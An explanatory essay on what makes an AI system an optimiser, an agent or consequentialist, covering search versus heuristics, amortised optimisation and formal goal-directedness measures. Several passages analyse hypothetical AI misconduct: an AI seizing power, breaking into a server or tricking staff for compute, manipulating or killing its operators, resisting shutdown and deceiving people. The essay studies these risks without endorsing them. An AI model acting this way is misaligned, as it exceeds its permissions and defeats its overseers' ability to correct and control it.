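A proposal on LessWrong tries to define an optimiser without mentioning search. It counts a system as an optimiser if, for a wide range of other objectives, we can describe a change that would make the system score unusually high, and this description is much shorter than describing an equally successful system from scratch. The idea is that an optimiser contains a general method for achieving things, so we only have to replace the objective.

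The description of the change must be concrete. Otherwise we could call a rock an optimiser by describing "this rock, but excellent at chess". A toaster isn't an optimiser, because its heating elements are of little use for anything except making toast. Humans and AI systems are supposed to qualify because we could describe a change to their values or emotions.

This resembles Flint's retargetability, but measures the change by the length of its description. Both programs need only a small change to play the version of the counter game in which taking the last counter loses. The program that uses remainders can subtract one from the pile before dividing by four, but somebody has to work out that rule, and another for every further objective, such as collecting as many counters as possible. The searching program needs only a new way to score the end of the game each time. The definition asks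 for a wide range of objectives because a single new objective may not distinguish the two programs.

One reader objected that some chess programs consist largely of chess-specific rules and a book of openings. Such a program would be hard to adapt to draughts, backgammon or Go, so the definition seemed to cover only general optimisers. The proposal's author replied that if the program still has a planning or search algorithm, we could keep that algorithm and replace the chess rules, the model of the game and the goal. The conversion needn't be easy, the author said, as long as the existing optimiser helps in building the new one. The author conceded that some optimisation algorithm might be useless for any other purpose, but couldn't think of one.

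That answer lets chess programs that search count as optimisers, but it also weakens the test. An idle laptop would help enormously with almost any objective, because a program for an existing laptop has a much shorter description than the program and the laptop together. By this definition, the laptop seems to be an optimiser before anyone has installed a program on it. To exclude it, the definition would have to require that the system already achieve something by the method we propose to reuse, and we would then have to look inside the system to identify that method.

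## Consequentialist behaviour, with and without search

In 2022, the alignment researcher Leo Gao suggested a different way to resolve the dispute about search. He kept "mesa-optimiser" for trained models that search internally, and called any model "consequentialist" if it brings about certain outcomes, whatever happens inside it. The new label is ambiguous, because "consequentialist" already had one meaning in ethics and others in AI safety.

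### What "consequentialist" can mean

In ethics, consequentialism is the theory that people should choose the action with the best consequences. Yudkowsky probably borrowed the word because the systems he writes about choose actions for their consequences, whether good or terrible. The word implies no moral approval in AI safety, so a burglar who cuts a phone line to delay the police is a consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense.

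Gao uses "consequentialist" to describe behaviour. A model is consequentialist to the extent that it steers the world into a narrow range of states and keeps doing so when something interferes. This applies Flint's idea of optimisation to a model. Gao treats it as a matter of degree and has no preference about where to set the threshold. A thermostat behaves this way, since it brings the room to the chosen temperature despite the weather.

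Yudkowsky's sense of "consequentialist" concerns reasoning. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia to which he contributed, defines consequentialist reasoning as selecting policies for their predicted consequences. A system that reasons this way does X because it predicts that X will lead to Y, and it prefers Y. According to the entry, this requires predicting the outcomes of different actions, ranking those outcomes, searching for actions that lead to high-ranking ones, and outputting those actions. The searching program for the counter game does all four within its tiny world, while the stored row of digits only outputs actions.

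Behaviour can serve a distant outcome without any reasoning of this kind. A squirrel that eats a nut today may have more offspring months later, through a long chain of digestion, survival and mating, but nothing in the squirrel needs to predict this. People can work towards an outcome that none of their ancestors encountered, as in Arbital's example of somebody who wants a well-lit room and thinks of a solar panel.

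Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, calls a preference consequentialist if it concerns only future states of the world. An AI that wants people to be in control of the world in the year 2100 could seize power now, do as it liked for decades, and hand power back in 2099. An AI that wants people to *remain* in control can't do this, because its preference also covers the years in between. Other preferences concern an agent's own conduct. An agent that wants there to be few lies in the world might tell one lie to prevent five, while an agent that wants never to lie would refuse.

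Byrnes is tempted to say that preferences purely about future states conflict with corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. His reason is that being able to switch an AI off whenever we want is a fact about a whole course of events. A commentator objected that preferences about whole courses of events are still preferences about physical consequences, and cited Alex Turner's finding that they can lead to more power-seeking than preferences about states. The objection seems right as far as it goes. A preference for people to remain in control restrains an AI because it is about human control. A preference for gaining power every year would also concern a whole course of events, but would not restrain it.

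An agent can reason about consequences without having the kind of preference Byrnes has in mind. It might compare many plans, predict where each leads, and reject any in which people ever lose control. Byrnes said he was thinking of agents like this, which constantly choose plans by searching, and that by a preference he meant whatever the search maximises.

### Winning without looking ahead

Gao's main example is AlphaGo, which has a policy network that suggests moves for a given board position and a tree search that explores how the game might continue after those moves. If Gao plays against the policy network alone, it keeps steering the game towards positions in which it wins, despite his attempts to prevent this. His moves are the disturbance, and the network compensates for them without the tree search.

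He thinks the same is true of basically any policy trained by reinforcement learning, because such a policy leads from a wide range of states to the few that earn a high reward. This can hold only to the degree that the training worked. He also assumes that the network doesn't run its own search between its input and its output, and it takes experiments to settle whether that is true.

Gao concludes that mesa-optimisers are the consequentialist models that get their results by explicit search. Other consequentialist models might use clever rules of thumb, symbol manipulation, or something else. He later added that the idea was basically the same as Demski's earlier one about controllers. It had cleared up his confusion about whether a language model that simulates an agent is a mesa-optimiser. Such a model can behave like a consequentialist even if it does little or no search and has a huge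 number of heuristics, as he guessed was true of the GPT models of the time.

One reader agreed but found the line between search and heuristics blurry, because a heuristic can perform parts of a search, such as comparing two alternatives or modifying one option to get another. A system built this way would rely partly on search and partly on heuristics, and would still steer towards outcomes.

Gao puts a lookup table at the far end, one that already contains the best answer for every possible situation. Gao rejects the view that such a table doesn't optimise anything and only stores optimisation that somebody did earlier. People put effort into designing the thermostat, and it only follows the simple rule they gave it, but the thermostat is still what keeps the room warm when the weather changes.

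The tables in the counter game are so small that if we fill them in with random legal moves, about one in 4,374 will be perfect. Such a table stores no past optimisation, because nothing selected its digits for winning. But it beats the same opponents from the same piles as a table that a search program filled in, and it responds just as well if somebody removes a counter during the game. So the steering doesn't depend on where the digits came from. Neither table compares moves during play, so any comparison must have happened before the game began.

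A complete chess table that plays well throughout could not arise by accident, so some earlier selection must have made it good. The table steers the game now, using the results of a search that happened in the past. Asking whether it "really" optimises adds nothing to that description.

Animals fall somewhere between the table and the planner. In a debate with Ngo in September 2021, Yudkowsky described how a cat that fails to catch a mouse gets small adjustments all over its brain. Later, much of what the cat does may look like retrieving stored patterns, with no obvious search. But those patterns are all directed at catching the mouse, because earlier successes and failures shaped them. Someone who inspected the cat's brain might find few parts that search, but would be wrong to conclude that the cat isn't trying to catch the mouse.

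Yudkowsky also gave a reason why tables and rule books work poorly in complicated environments. Even a simple goal may require complicated behaviour, because the right action depends on many details of the situation. To match an intelligent person, a rule book would need a vast number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". Suppose a scientist will run twenty experiments in a row, each with two possible results, with each result determining what to try next. A complete plan written in advance would have to cover 2^20 sequences of results, or about a million, whereas a scientist who chooses the next experiment after seeing each result only has to deal with the sequence that occurs.

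### Direct and amortised optimisation

Trained networks, like the table, do most of their work in advance, but they also give answers for cases that were not in their training data. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which Beren Millidge wrote at the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes two kinds of optimiser. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each situation when it arises. An amortised optimiser has learned a mapping from situations to good responses, and applies it. Just as amortising a loan spreads its cost over many payments, amortised optimisation spreads the work of gathering solved examples and learning from them over many later answers, each of which takes little extra computation.

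We can find square roots both ways. The direct method is Flint's program with n in place of 2, so it minimises (x² − n)². It takes roughly 1,300 steps to find √2.

The amortised method starts from solved examples, such as √1 = 1 and √4 = 2. The straight line through these two points is (n + 2)/3, so we can estimate any square root with one addition and one division. For n = 2 this gives 1.333, which is about 6 per cent too low. More examples and a more flexible curve would reduce the error, but we would have to solve every example first. If we run the direct program a thousand times to get the examples, the learned curve saves work only after we have used it about a thousand times, or more if fitting the curve also takes much computation.

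When n is 100, far outside the range of the examples, the direct program reaches 10 in about 24 steps with only the number changed. The line gives 34, and nothing in the formula shows that this answer is any worse than the earlier one.

Direct optimisation also relies on something fitted to familiar cases. Somebody chose the program's step size of 0.001 with small numbers in mind, and for any n above 250 the program overshoots and never settles on the root.

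Millidge makes the same comparison for chess. A program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing power. It builds a new tree of continuations for every move and can play better by searching deeper. A network that maps positions directly to moves would first have to be trained on millions of games. After training, it needs only a single pass to choose a move, but its play in unfamiliar positions depends entirely on how well the learned mapping generalises to them. Reward also has a different role in the two designs. A direct optimiser uses it to choose between actions, whereas a policy that learned from reward no longer uses it and instead repeats and generalises whatever was rewarded in training.

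Millidge argues that direct and amortised optimisers would not converge even with unlimited computing power. The direct optimiser would find the best solution to the problem, while the amortised one would arrive at the best possible estimate of what solutions look like, given its data. He applies this to the idea of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. The training data contains only people's guesses about what such a textbook might say, so a model that predicts the data better will reproduce those guesses more faithfully.

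One reader pointed out that this depends on how we use the computing power. With reinforcement learning, we could use it to give the system more experience, and with unlimited computing power the data would cover everything that can happen. The limit Millidge describes therefore comes from a fixed dataset. It applies to a model that only imitates existing text, and much less to one that keeps trying things and learning from the results.

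Many strong systems combine direct and amortised optimisation. AlphaGo's tree search concentrates on moves that its network has learned tend to be good, and it uses a learned estimate of a position's value instead of following every line to the end. Without such help, direct optimisation struggles when there are very many possible actions, or when chance and hidden information play a large part. According to Millidge, people also combine the two, relying on learned responses when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and planning when a task is new and matters to them. He regards a language model's written chain of reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimisation, although each word comes from an amortised mapping.

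A mesa-optimiser must come out of training, while engineers can write a direct optimiser by hand, though a reader of a later summary thought the two sounded almost exactly alike. In Millidge's terms, the worry about mesa-optimisers is that training an amortised mapping might produce a direct optimiser inside it, because solving the problem afresh is sometimes the best way to get the answer. He thought this would be quite hard for networks with a fixed number of layers and no way to loop. A critic thought he was too confident, because such networks can compute a very large range of things and nobody knows what a direct optimiser requires.

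### Search that steers nothing

The square-root program also shows that a system can optimise without any consequentialist reasoning. Its objective measures only how close x² is to n. The program doesn't predict what will happen after it prints its answer, and it would print the same number whatever the consequences.

A trained network can do something similar. Millidge mentions the discovery that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems, in which they find the line that best fits some points. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4.1) and (3, 5.9) and asks what goes with 4. Among lines through zero, the slope with the smallest total squared error is 27.9/14, or about 1.99, so the answer is about 7.97. A network might find this slope by improving an estimate from layer to layer. If it does, and it represents the error it is reducing, it meets Hubinger and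 colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser, even though it has no tendency to bring about any particular state of the world.

Gao's subset claim is therefore true by definition if we count a model as a mesa-optimiser only when it uses its search to achieve things in the world. It is false under the original definition, which also allows searches over mere outputs, because the two classes then overlap and neither contains the other. A trained network that won at chess by choosing its moves through an internal search would belong to both. The thermostat behaves like a consequentialist without searching, while the regression network searches without using the search to achieve anything in the world.

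Yudkowsky insists that every output of an AI has effects in the world, and this is true of the 7.97 too, since an engineer might read it and close a bridge. But the network didn't select the number for its effect on the bridge, and would have given the same number if the effect had been different. If we instead rewarded the network based on what happens to the bridge, we would be selecting for those effects, and could no longer rely on the qualification to protect us.

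### The plan and the planner

Much of the 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky concerned systems that seem to lie just on the safe side of this line. Ngo observed that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises what the eyes see, does impressive work without pursuing goals. He asked why a planning system couldn't similarly have no preference about which plans it outputs. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan is a path through time to some outcome, and finding a good one means selecting by outcome. He thought it made no difference whether a mind did the selecting or a mindless time machine that output whatever would lead to the most paperclips.

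Ngo then described his idea more exactly. Suppose we give a system a hypothetical situation and a goal, and it describes a plan that would achieve the goal in that situation. It must reason about consequences to find the plan, but it doesn't choose what to say in order to achieve something in its own situation.

Yudkowsky accepted that this was a coherent design and might be somewhat less dangerous. He doubted that training would produce it, since a system that learns to plan in hypothetical cases needn't end up with goals that concern only those cases. He added that if somebody entered a description of the real world as the hypothetical situation, the same system would produce dangerous real-world plans without any internal change. Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, noted that describing a plan is different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that a single line of code would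 turn the planner into a system that acts.

Yudkowsky thinks the danger depends on how hard the plan is to find. A program that prints "go save the world" outputs a very safe but useless plan. If people can't come up with a plan that works, a system that can must model many complicated things accurately and work out how to deal with them. Ngo hoped that training could at least influence how such a system divided its effort, so that it spent 99 per cent on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent 1 per cent of its thinking on how to kill its operators.

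Yudkowsky seems right that a plan can do harm no matter who carries it out. If we ask a planner for the cheapest way to make a medicine, it may describe one that poisons a river, because we didn't rule that out. But the planner won't necessarily hide the poisoning from people who read the plan. Its search would favour hiding it only if plans scored higher when people went on to approve them or carry them out. So Ngo's distinction between finding a plan and choosing what to say matters, but it removes only the danger of deception. A planner that learns from people's approval of its plans may well lose that protection.

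The debate also left open how hard a task must be for the argument to apply. Ngo pointed out that AI systems already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without searching generally enough to even try to take over the world. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that part of what separates a chess player from something far more dangerous is the ability to learn new domains. When another researcher later retold the argument using curing cancer as the task, a critic substituted beating a grandmaster at chess, which kept the argument's form but made its conclusion plainly false.

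Defenders answered that a chess program considers only legal moves on a board, which we can describe completely, while curing cancer involves the rest of the world. The critic agreed that this difference mattered but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty, and not with tasks half as hard or ten times as hard. Nobody gave a figure for the threshold. We can infer from the structure of planning that a sufficiently general planner would be dangerous, but not which useful tasks need one.

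### Goals pursued only in some contexts

An AI might also plan well in one area of its work and hardly at all in another. In the unfinished dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a researcher called Matt and his co-author debate how far this could go. Matt distinguishes a system that pursues one fixed goal in every context from one that can pursue goals but whose goals, if any, depend on the context. He thinks a highly capable system must be able to pursue goals but need not have one fixed goal.

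Their main example is an AI that can carry out a six-month research project in machine learning. To do this, it has to set subgoals, test ideas and revise its plans. At some point it needs more computing power, and there are processors on a server it has no permission to use. It could look for passwords or trick somebody into granting access. The co-author expects an AI capable of the research to try this. Matt thinks it might not, even if it knows how people break into servers.

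Matt was describing an AI that learns by imitating people, though the co-author first took him to mean one with a rule against taking over servers. Such an AI could become good at combining people's research tactics in new ways, but if stealing computing power isn't one of those tactics, the idea wouldn't come up. A system could also choose its chess moves by looking ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard. Matt therefore doesn't think consequentialism varies along a single scale, and he separates what a system knows about from what it plans over.

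The co-author replied that research keeps presenting new obstacles, so a researcher must constantly notice what is missing, work out where to get it, and get it. An AI that has learned to do this across thousands of different problems would do the same when it runs out of computing power. The co-author claimed that any truly novel project has more than ten identifiable steps that differ more from the training data than breaking into the server does. Matt could not refute this, but the argument depends on measuring that difference, and neither of them could say how to do so.

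Matt had evidence that what a model can use may depend on context. Some language models could name Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, couldn't name her son. Such a model could more easily plan a trick on Cruise that required naming his mother than a trick on her that required naming her son. The co-author granted that some facts are harder to retrieve than others, but held that the general habit of looking for what one needs would be available in every context.

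They also disagreed about whether trained habits last. Matt imagined rewarding an AI for doing research in the style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. He expected this to change which ideas the AI thought of but not its goal, so it would keep missing some good strategies. The co-author expected an AI that had worked on a problem for six months to notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas and start practising them. If the co-author is right, the habits most likely to disappear are those that get in the way of the goal, such as a reluctance to break into servers.

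The co-author thought that language models mostly lacked robust planning, meaning planning that still works when completely new obstacles appear. This judgement was about models from around the time of OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, and the co-author already thought long chains of reasoning might change it. Matt doubted that robust planning required a new kind of algorithm. A chess program with excellent learned evaluations plays far better than one with a few crude rules, even when both run the same tree search. Better stored judgement can make behaviour more consequentialist without adding any search.

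### What arguments about risk require

Some arguments about the dangers of AI assume only that a system steers reliably. The most basic is that a trained model may competently pursue the wrong thing. The network that collects keys it has no use for does this by following a simple rule. Gao calls consequentialist models scary because of this steering, not because of search.

But the steering must still work outside the conditions of training. The line that gives 34 as the square root of 100 is wrong, but it isn't pursuing a wrong goal. Gao allows that models without search may fail this way more often, losing their skill along with their goal, while models that search may stay skilful but aim at the wrong target. He also accepts that training that favours simplicity might produce mostly models that search.

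Another argument is that almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Gao says this requires neither search nor an explicit utility function. That is true of a system whose training rewarded such behaviour, because it can repeat what was rewarded. Predicting that a system will discover a new way to gain resources requires a further assumption. Arbital notes that when we infer that a paperclip-making AI would improve its own intelligence, we assume it can forecast the results of doing so. A thermostat would keep the room warm for longer if it stopped people from unplugging it, but it has no way to discover this.

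The same distinction applies to deception. A model without search can learn to deceive from examples in its training data, or its other habits may happen to extend more easily to deceiving people than to obeying them. It is harder for such a model to invent a deception that nobody has demonstrated. A searching model can generate plans it has never tried and keep those that score well, whereas a model without search, as Gao says, must somehow be able to predict that a deceptive action will succeed. The dispute over the possible theft of computing power in Matt's example is about this ability.

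The claim that a system could suddenly behave very differently from before depends most on search at run time. Millidge says that a direct optimiser can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour if it gets enough computing power, while an amortised one should mostly stay close to what it learned. In 2021, Yudkowsky expected the first really dangerous AI to have a dial that someone could turn up to make it more capable. The game-playing program MuZero had one, because it could search deeper, but GPT-3 did not. Newer language models that reason at length have something like that dial, because they can spend more or less computation on the same question.

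We can test whether a model pursues the wrong thing by changing its surroundings and watching what it does. Testing whether it can find strategies absent from its training is much harder. Matt's co-author notes that we would need to know a good deal about the model's history, because an action that looks like an ingenious response to a new obstacle may be copied from its training data.

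## Optimisation as the best explanation of behaviour

Someone playing chess against Stockfish usually can't predict its next move, but can be almost certain that it will win. Yudkowsky uses this example in his wiki entry *Optimization* to explain why he calls optimisation a viewpoint. We take that viewpoint on a process when assuming it has a target makes some properties of the outcome easy to predict. The player can predict who will win without reproducing Stockfish's calculations, just by knowing that it plays to win and plays extremely well.

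By contrast, we can predict the path of a ball rolling down a rugged mountain by working out which way is downhill at each point, until the ball falls into a pit and gets stuck. If we assumed the ball was trying to reach the bottom, our prediction would be worse, because we would expect it to avoid the pits. Yudkowsky therefore counts Stockfish as more of an optimiser than the ball.

In the entry, an optimisation process also searches for actions and plans that it predicts will reach an improbable target, which adds a condition on what happens inside the system. A chess network that won without searching wouldn't meet this condition, although we could predict the results of its games just as easily by assuming it had a target. Researchers who have tried to measure how well goals explain behaviour start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and mostly leave search out.

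### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett proposed that agents differ from other things in how we find it useful to explain them. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) builds on two of his strategies for explaining behaviour. Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent that chooses its actions based on its beliefs and desires.

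The intentional stance is useless for explaining a falling stone. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance makes sense. We can describe it as a device that starts heating when the temperature is too low, or as an agent that keeps the temperature near a chosen value, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

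Orseau and colleagues add the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal can be described simply as winning. So the intentional stance can be a natural way to explain even a system that only reacts to the current position.

### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

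Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation of probabilities. An observer watches a system and considers two kinds of hypothesis. A device hypothesis is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent hypothesis is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually does what best serves it. If both kinds are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

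One experiment applied this to a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. With four possible last moves and six things that can be in front, there are 24 situations and about 2.8 × 10^14 possible rules. An agent takes a best route to one of the balloons, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer doesn't know the correct rule, goal or rate of mistakes, so the calculation averages over them.

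The table gives the number of bits each kind of hypothesis needs to encode some of the paths. Fewer bits mean a better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
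| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

A system that goes straight to the magenta balloon is about 940 times more likely to be an agent than a device. A system that takes nearly twice as long as necessary to reach the blue balloon also counts as an agent, because the blue balloon is hard to reach with a simple rule. For the path that changes direction, the agent hypothesis allows the goal to change partway. If the goal has to stay fixed, the agent hypothesis needs 132.9 bits and the device hypothesis explains the path better.

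The random path shows a weakness of comparing only two kinds of hypothesis. The calculation gives a 92 per cent probability that the system is a device. But simply listing the 100 choices among four directions takes 200 bits, so neither hypothesis explains the path.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) raises two further problems. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour already has a very short description, and no goal can shorten it. The comparison also considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, so this method might count it as an agent.

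### Whether the system would have acted differently

Kenton and colleagues take from Dennett the idea that agents act for reasons. They define an agent as a system that would have followed a different policy if its actions had had different effects. The rock fails this test because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit passes, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

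Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, it gets the cheese with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that wants the cheese will start choosing left once it has had enough trials to notice the change.

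Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. It also changes its choice if the ice starts sending it the wrong way most of the time, but it stops adapting to the ice if the experimenters make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. This suggests that the mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind correctly identifies all the decisions and goals in a system, but the proof relies on strong assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally in every situation and can respond to every change.

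A thermostat doesn't pass this test on its own. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once training has ended, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues conclude that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes from the process that created them.

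The implications for a language-model agent are less clear. Suppose we tell Claude Code that a command which used to save files now deletes them. It will probably stop using the command, even without retraining. We could say it is an agent because it has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions. Or we could say its policy already covered messages like ours, so the message was only a new input and the policy stayed the same.

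*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) identifies the source of this ambiguity. The test depends on a distinction between ordinary variables, such as where the cheese is today, and "mechanism" variables, such as the probability that the cheese is on the right. Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism variable. We can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and their procedure finds an agent only in the description that includes them.

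### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. This requires a model of how a system with that goal behaves, and the model can't assume perfect play, because systems can pursue goals clumsily. For each level of success that a system could have, they therefore take the policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible. (A measure of randomness is called entropy, hence the name *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.) The score comes from whichever of these model policies best predicts the actual behaviour:

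score = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log₂ π′(d | o) − log₂(1/n) ) ]

Here d is the choice the system makes, o is what it observed, n is the number of options it had, and π′ is a model policy. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and the expectation E averages over its actual behaviour. For a single decision, the model policies have the form

π′(d | o) = e^(βu(d)) / Σ e^(βu(d′))

where u(d) is the expected utility of option d, and the sum runs over all options d′. The number β measures how reliably the model chooses good options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best option.

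Suppose a mouse can go towards the cheese or away from it, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log-probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72, compared with −1 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in bits |
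|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 1 |

Yudkowsky's measure assigns 1 bit to getting the cheese and 0 to missing it, so even a mouse that moves at random averages half a bit. MacDermott and colleagues give that mouse zero, because knowing the goal doesn't help predict its movements.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that the result was an accident, but they suggest giving avoidance a negative score if one wants to distinguish it from seeking. Doubling all utilities leaves the score unchanged, because halving β compensates. In Wentworth's account of optimisation as compression, the number of bits can change when utilities are doubled.

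If we treat each of the twelve piles as a separate decision and suppose that the goal is to win against a perfect opponent, the policy that plays the counter game perfectly scores 12.1 bits in total. This matches its optimisation power, since the moves that make the policy rare are exactly the ones we would predict from the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested their measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system tries to get from the top left corner to the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes blows the system towards it. They first made policies worse by adding random moves. The score for the environment's actual reward fell from 2.4 with random moves 10 per cent of the time to 0.2 with random moves 50 per cent of the time.

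They then widened the goal from one square to four and tested an optimal policy for each version. They calculated one score for the actual goal, and another by letting a small neural network look for whichever goal best explained the behaviour:

| Goal squares | Score for the actual goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

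The score for the actual goal mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that a policy is optimising for the goal. The score for the goal found by search stays high. An optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicts its route better than the actual goal does. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best goal, which may be why the goal it found scored lower than the actual goal when there was only one goal square.

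The score describes behaviour only in the situations that a system usually encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of the grid and get very different scores. The rock in the pipe also remains a problem. If we count its possible sizes as its options, it always has the size that blocks the water, and the score doesn't depend on what would happen with a wider pipe. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also calculating the score after experimental changes to the environment, which would combine their measure with the causal test.

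### When any goal is allowed

Suppose a mouse always goes left, while the cheese is equally often on the left and on the right. The mouse gets the cheese half the time, so it scores zero for wanting cheese. But if we allow goals about where it ends up, we can say it wants to be on the left, and it scores 1 bit. Another mouse might go left on some days and right on others, following a fixed but pointless list. If we allow goals about its own actions on each day, we can say it wants to follow the list, and it also scores 1 bit per day.

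Every policy without randomness gets the highest possible score for some goal about its own actions, but choosing that goal is like naming a target after the fact. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. They avoid the problem by restricting goals to selected variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative. Orseau and colleagues also restrict the goals, allowing each agent only one of four balloons as its goal.

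A restriction can also hide a real goal. If a recommendation system is trying to change its users' political opinions and we measure only how long they watch, it may look less goal-directed than it is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as the evidence provided by certain variables, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system affects one thing only through another, its score for the nearer thing is at least as high as its score for the more distant one, provided we allow every goal about each. This leaves the earlier problem with Filan's liver unsolved, because the liver's score for the bank balance is never higher than its score for the steps that lead to it, and we still have to choose where to stop.

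### When the source code is available

Filan objected to defining optimisers by how we predict them, because anyone with a program's source code can predict it mechanically. If this predictability disqualified a program, a chess program would stop being an optimiser once somebody published its code.

Yudkowsky's 2026 wording avoids this result because it doesn't require mechanical prediction to be impossible. He points out in *Optimization* that we could in principle know Stockfish in more detail than the rolling ball, which is affected by physical noise. Stockfish is still more of an optimiser, because thinking about where its moves lead is so useful for predicting what happens. Someone with the code could run it to find every move, but would predict the winner much faster from Stockfish's goal.

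Describing a system's behaviour by its goal can also take fewer bits than describing the system itself. Suppose the numbers that define a Go network take up 100 million bits. Someone who knows only that the network plays to win might need another 2 bits per move, on average, to record which good move it chose. The goal and the extra bits then describe a 100-move game in little more than 200 bits, far fewer than the network takes up.

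But after 50 million moves, the extra bits also add up to 100 million, and from then on a copy of the network is the shorter description. If a goal leaves some fixed share of the behaviour unexplained, an exact mechanical description will always end up shorter. So the reply to Filan depends on how much behaviour we want to describe, and on whether we care about every move or only about who wins.

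It also depends on whether we penalise computation. Orseau and colleagues consider a version of their method in which a device can be any program, with shorter programs more probable. A program can contain a general planner and a goal, so whatever we can describe as an agent, we can also describe as a device by adding the planner. This lengthens the description by a fixed number of bits, however long we watch. They therefore suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty doesn't apply to the planning in agent hypotheses, so nearly everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose penalising goals more heavily, for example by counting the length of each goal twice. I find this arbitrary, because they give no reason for doubling the length rather than, say, tripling it.

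Filan wanted a way to find out whether a program optimises before running it, and none of these methods provides one. Orseau and colleagues need a record of behaviour, Kenton and colleagues need experiments, and MacDermott and colleagues must be able to run different policies in the environment. A goal can still be a good explanation when the source code is available, but these methods don't find it by reading the code.

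### Whether the verdict depends on the observer

One reader of Filan's post argued that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand how something works. Bubbles in boiling water seem to be born, grow, divide and die like bacteria, but nobody thinks they're alive, because we know the physics. Filan replied that he could fully understand a program for the multi-armed bandit problem, and build one whenever he liked, and it would still seem to him to be optimising. His example shows that understanding a mechanism needn't make the goal irrelevant, but it doesn't show that every observer would see the program as optimising.

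Orseau and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can use each kind of explanation. For example, in the counter game with piles of up to 12,000 counters, specifying one policy among all the possible ones takes about 19,000 bits. If we know that the policy wins whenever it can, we need only about 4,800 bits, to record what it does with the 3,000 piles from which every move loses. The goal is therefore an excellent explanation for an observer who knows nothing else, but someone who knows the rule about remainders can describe every move in a single line and doesn't need the goal.

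We can't remove the observer by always using the shortest description, because no general method can find it and which description is shortest depends somewhat on the language we use.

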